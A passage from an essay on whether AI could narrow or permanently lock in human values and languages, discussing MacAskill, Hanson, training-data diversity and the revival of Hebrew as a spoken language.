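MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but may then set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) describes as contentious both this pattern of early flexibility and later rigidity and the assumptions that society is flexible now and that people can shape its future values. MacAskill's later essay explains why the pattern might hold in future even if it hasn't in the past. Values have kept changing because rulers die, children don't simply adopt their parents' views, and inventions and rivals upset those in power. Advanced AI could remove each of these causes. People might live indefinitely, or choose the preferences of the AI systems and even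 the children who succeed them. A single world power would have no rivals, and a society that had already discovered nearly everything would face few new inventions.

The means of permanent control would not have to exist at the start. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty years to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

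None of these mechanisms involves narrow training data or the loss of languages. Most require someone with great power who wants certain values to last. Finnveden and colleagues define global value lock-in as the point after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than seemed possible before, and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Narrow training data might shrink that set if officials and the AI systems advising them all learned from a limited range of text, but it wouldn't stop anyone from adopting other values later.

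A narrowing that lasted only a few decades could still have a permanent effect, depending on when it happened. MacAskill worries that when people gain the ability to design their successors, they will build in the moral norms of the day. If AI had narrowed those norms by then, the successors could inherit the narrower set. But anyone writing a constitution for an AGI would choose its values deliberately, and could include some that were rare in the training data.

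In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of the book on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations outlive their members, and their values change anyway. The stored copies are meant to solve this problem because, unlike a city's founders, they could be brought back and asked what they meant. But that requires a copy with the intended values, and researchers can't yet reliably measure the values of today's models. Hanson also thinks MacAskill's remedy could backfire, because a central authority strong enough to protect a variety of values from competition would be strong enough to freeze them.

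Even writers who take lock-in seriously have doubts about the case for it. The Cold Takes blogger, who had argued that this could be the most important century, calls his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* grants that events this century could have lasting effects, but objects that MacAskill gives no evidence that they would predictably make the future better or worse. The same gap exists for training data, where someone would have to show both that the values left after a narrowing would last and that they were worse than the mixture they replaced.

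### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson expects a world with few distinct cultures to decay rather than stay fixed. He argues in his 2025 Overcoming Bias essay, *Our Big Oops*, that cultures have improved through a kind of natural selection, which requires many different cultures and some pressure that removes the ones that work badly. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine or disease tended to destroy any that adopted harmful customs, and their neighbours took their place.

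Since then, according to Hanson, nations have absorbed the peasant cultures, and the world's elites have merged into a single culture. Peace and wealth have removed most of the pressure, while activists change social norms faster than before. Norms can therefore drift in harmful directions, and few separate cultures are left to replace the ones where this happens. Hanson's main example is falling birth rates. He makes an exception for technology and business, where people can easily try something different on their own.

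If these trends continue, Hanson expects the world's population and economy to shrink until small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and the Haredi Jews, take over. A group of a million that doubled every twenty years would pass a billion in 200 years. He thinks the descendants of these groups would then form a rich global culture that would also drift. Dorian cited the Amish as people who had kept their minority language, so if Hanson is right, at least one small language would outlast the culture that seems to threaten it.

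The forecast assumes that birth rates in these groups stay high for two centuries and that few of their children leave. There is also some evidence against Hanson's picture of a single world culture. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* reports that answers to the World Values Survey became more different between countries from the 1980s to 2020. This doesn't refute Hanson, because elites could have converged while whole populations moved apart, but it suggests that national values were not already merging when chatbots arrived. The finding also provides a baseline for later rounds of the survey, which should show countries moving apart more slowly or starting to converge if AI is making values more uniform.

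Narrowing may not be permanent, because values can drift even when there is little variety among them. But if Hanson is right, even temporary narrowing could do serious damage.

### Sources of new variety

A developer can replace a model within months, so there should be many chances to correct values that are too narrow. Schneier and Palmer (2026), in *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, suggest training models on informal speech, since most of the language people produce is spoken and today's models learn mainly from writing. For a language that people rarely write, recordings may be the only large source, though a community may want to control their use, as Te Hiku does.

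*A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) also emphasizes the need for new material, comparing generative AI to compost. AI breaks existing culture down into a fairly uniform mass, but people can grow new combinations from it if they keep adding fresh material. Whether the mass hardens into a monoculture therefore depends on how much people still create for themselves.

Archives give developers another source of variety, since a company in 2060 could still train a model on text from before chatbots existed. But like the published records of medicinal plants, archives hold only what somebody wrote down, and they can't supply what a community would have thought about later events.

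Competition between companies could also help, since everyone in Qiu and colleagues' model consults the same AI. If the 100 people with trust of 0.1 were split evenly among four AIs, each of which learned only from its own users, the product for each group would be 25 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.25, well below the threshold. But real companies train on much of the same web, including text from their rivals' models, so their loops could partly merge. Having developers in different countries doesn't guarantee different values either, since Haslett and colleagues got American-leaning answers from Chinese models too.

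### Is all variety worth keeping?

A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias points out that many practices disappearing as cultures converge are cruel, including slavery, ritual killing and denying women an education. Few people who value cultural diversity would want these back, so a narrower range of values isn't always a loss.

In the example of the 90 and the ten, the minority does most of the moving, whatever the merits of its view, so the cause of the convergence still matters. The pull that moves a few defenders of slavery toward the majority today would also have moved a few early abolitionists toward accepting slavery when most people did. Convergence is better evidence of progress when people have heard the arguments and changed their minds than when they have all consulted the same assistant. For this reason MacAskill wants to preserve a variety of values while people debate which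 are best, though Hanson doubts that careful debate has changed values much in the past.

Sourati (2026) reviews research from psychology, linguistics and computer science and argues that groups will become worse at solving problems and adapting to change if language models standardize how people write and reason. People who approach a problem in different ways are less likely to all make the same mistake. Hanson makes a similar argument about cultures but concedes that splitting the world into small, insular groups would greatly slow innovation.

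A shared language helps trade, science and friendship, and the young women of Oberwart had good reasons to want the opportunities that German offered. But people can have most of these benefits without giving up their first language, as Icelanders who speak English do. The benefits are therefore a strong reason to learn a dominant language, but a much weaker reason for parents to stop speaking their first language to their children.

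### How Hebrew became a spoken language again

Efforts to reverse language shift are common. Spolsky, in *Conditions for Language Revitalization*, lists special courses planned for 1995 in European languages from Asturian to Welsh. But no language other than Hebrew is known to have gone from no native speakers to millions. Zuckermann and Walsh (2011), in *Stop, revive, survive*, call Hebrew the most successful known revival of a "sleeping" language, and count more than 120 years of work on its revival.

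Hebrew stopped being anyone's mother tongue in about the second century CE, but Jews went on praying, studying and writing in it. By the mid-nineteenth century, traders in Jerusalem were also using a simple spoken form, because some spoke Yiddish and others Arabic or Judaeo-Spanish. Meanwhile, European authors had tried to write modern literature using only biblical vocabulary, which made it hard to describe the world around them. In 1886 the novelist known as Mendele Mocher Sfarim began adding words from later periods of Hebrew, and others soon copied his style.

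Children still had to learn to speak Hebrew. Eliezer and Devora Ben-Yehuda brought up their son Itamar, born in 1882, to be the first modern native speaker. The first school to teach in Hebrew opened in 1886 in Rishon LeZion, a Jewish farming settlement in Palestine. *The Role of Children in the Revival of Hebrew* describes schools as a major force in spreading the spoken language and the introduction of Hebrew preschools as crucial. Jewish immigrants arriving from many countries had no common everyday language, so their children had a practical reason to use Hebrew with each other.

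Even so, the change took decades. In the mid-1920s, after Hebrew had become an official language of British-ruled Palestine, about a fifth of Jewish schoolchildren there were still learning in other languages. A poll of 906 kindergarten children in Jerusalem found only 67 who spoke nothing but Hebrew at home. Students in Tel Aviv formed a "battalion" that pressed people to stop using other languages in public. By 2014 Hebrew had about 6.6 million native speakers.

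Few endangered languages have these advantages. Māori people can already all talk to each other in English, so they don't need Māori as a common language the way the immigrants needed Hebrew. Written records are often missing too. JNS's *Inspired by Hebrew, scholar helps revive dying Aboriginal Australian languages* contrasts the centuries of writing available to Ben-Yehuda with the lack of records in Aboriginal languages. Zuckermann worked from a dictionary when he began helping to revive one of them, Barngarla, in 2011.

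Modern Hebrew also mixes features from different periods and shows the influence of Yiddish and other languages, so the revival didn't restore the old language exactly. Although it was the most successful reversal of language shift, it didn't increase the number of languages in use at home, because many families who adopted Hebrew gave up Yiddish, Judaeo-Spanish or Arabic.

An AI model trained on the old texts could have made parts of this work easier by suggesting modern words or drafting schoolbooks. But the first parents would still have had to speak to their children in a language nobody around them had grown up with.
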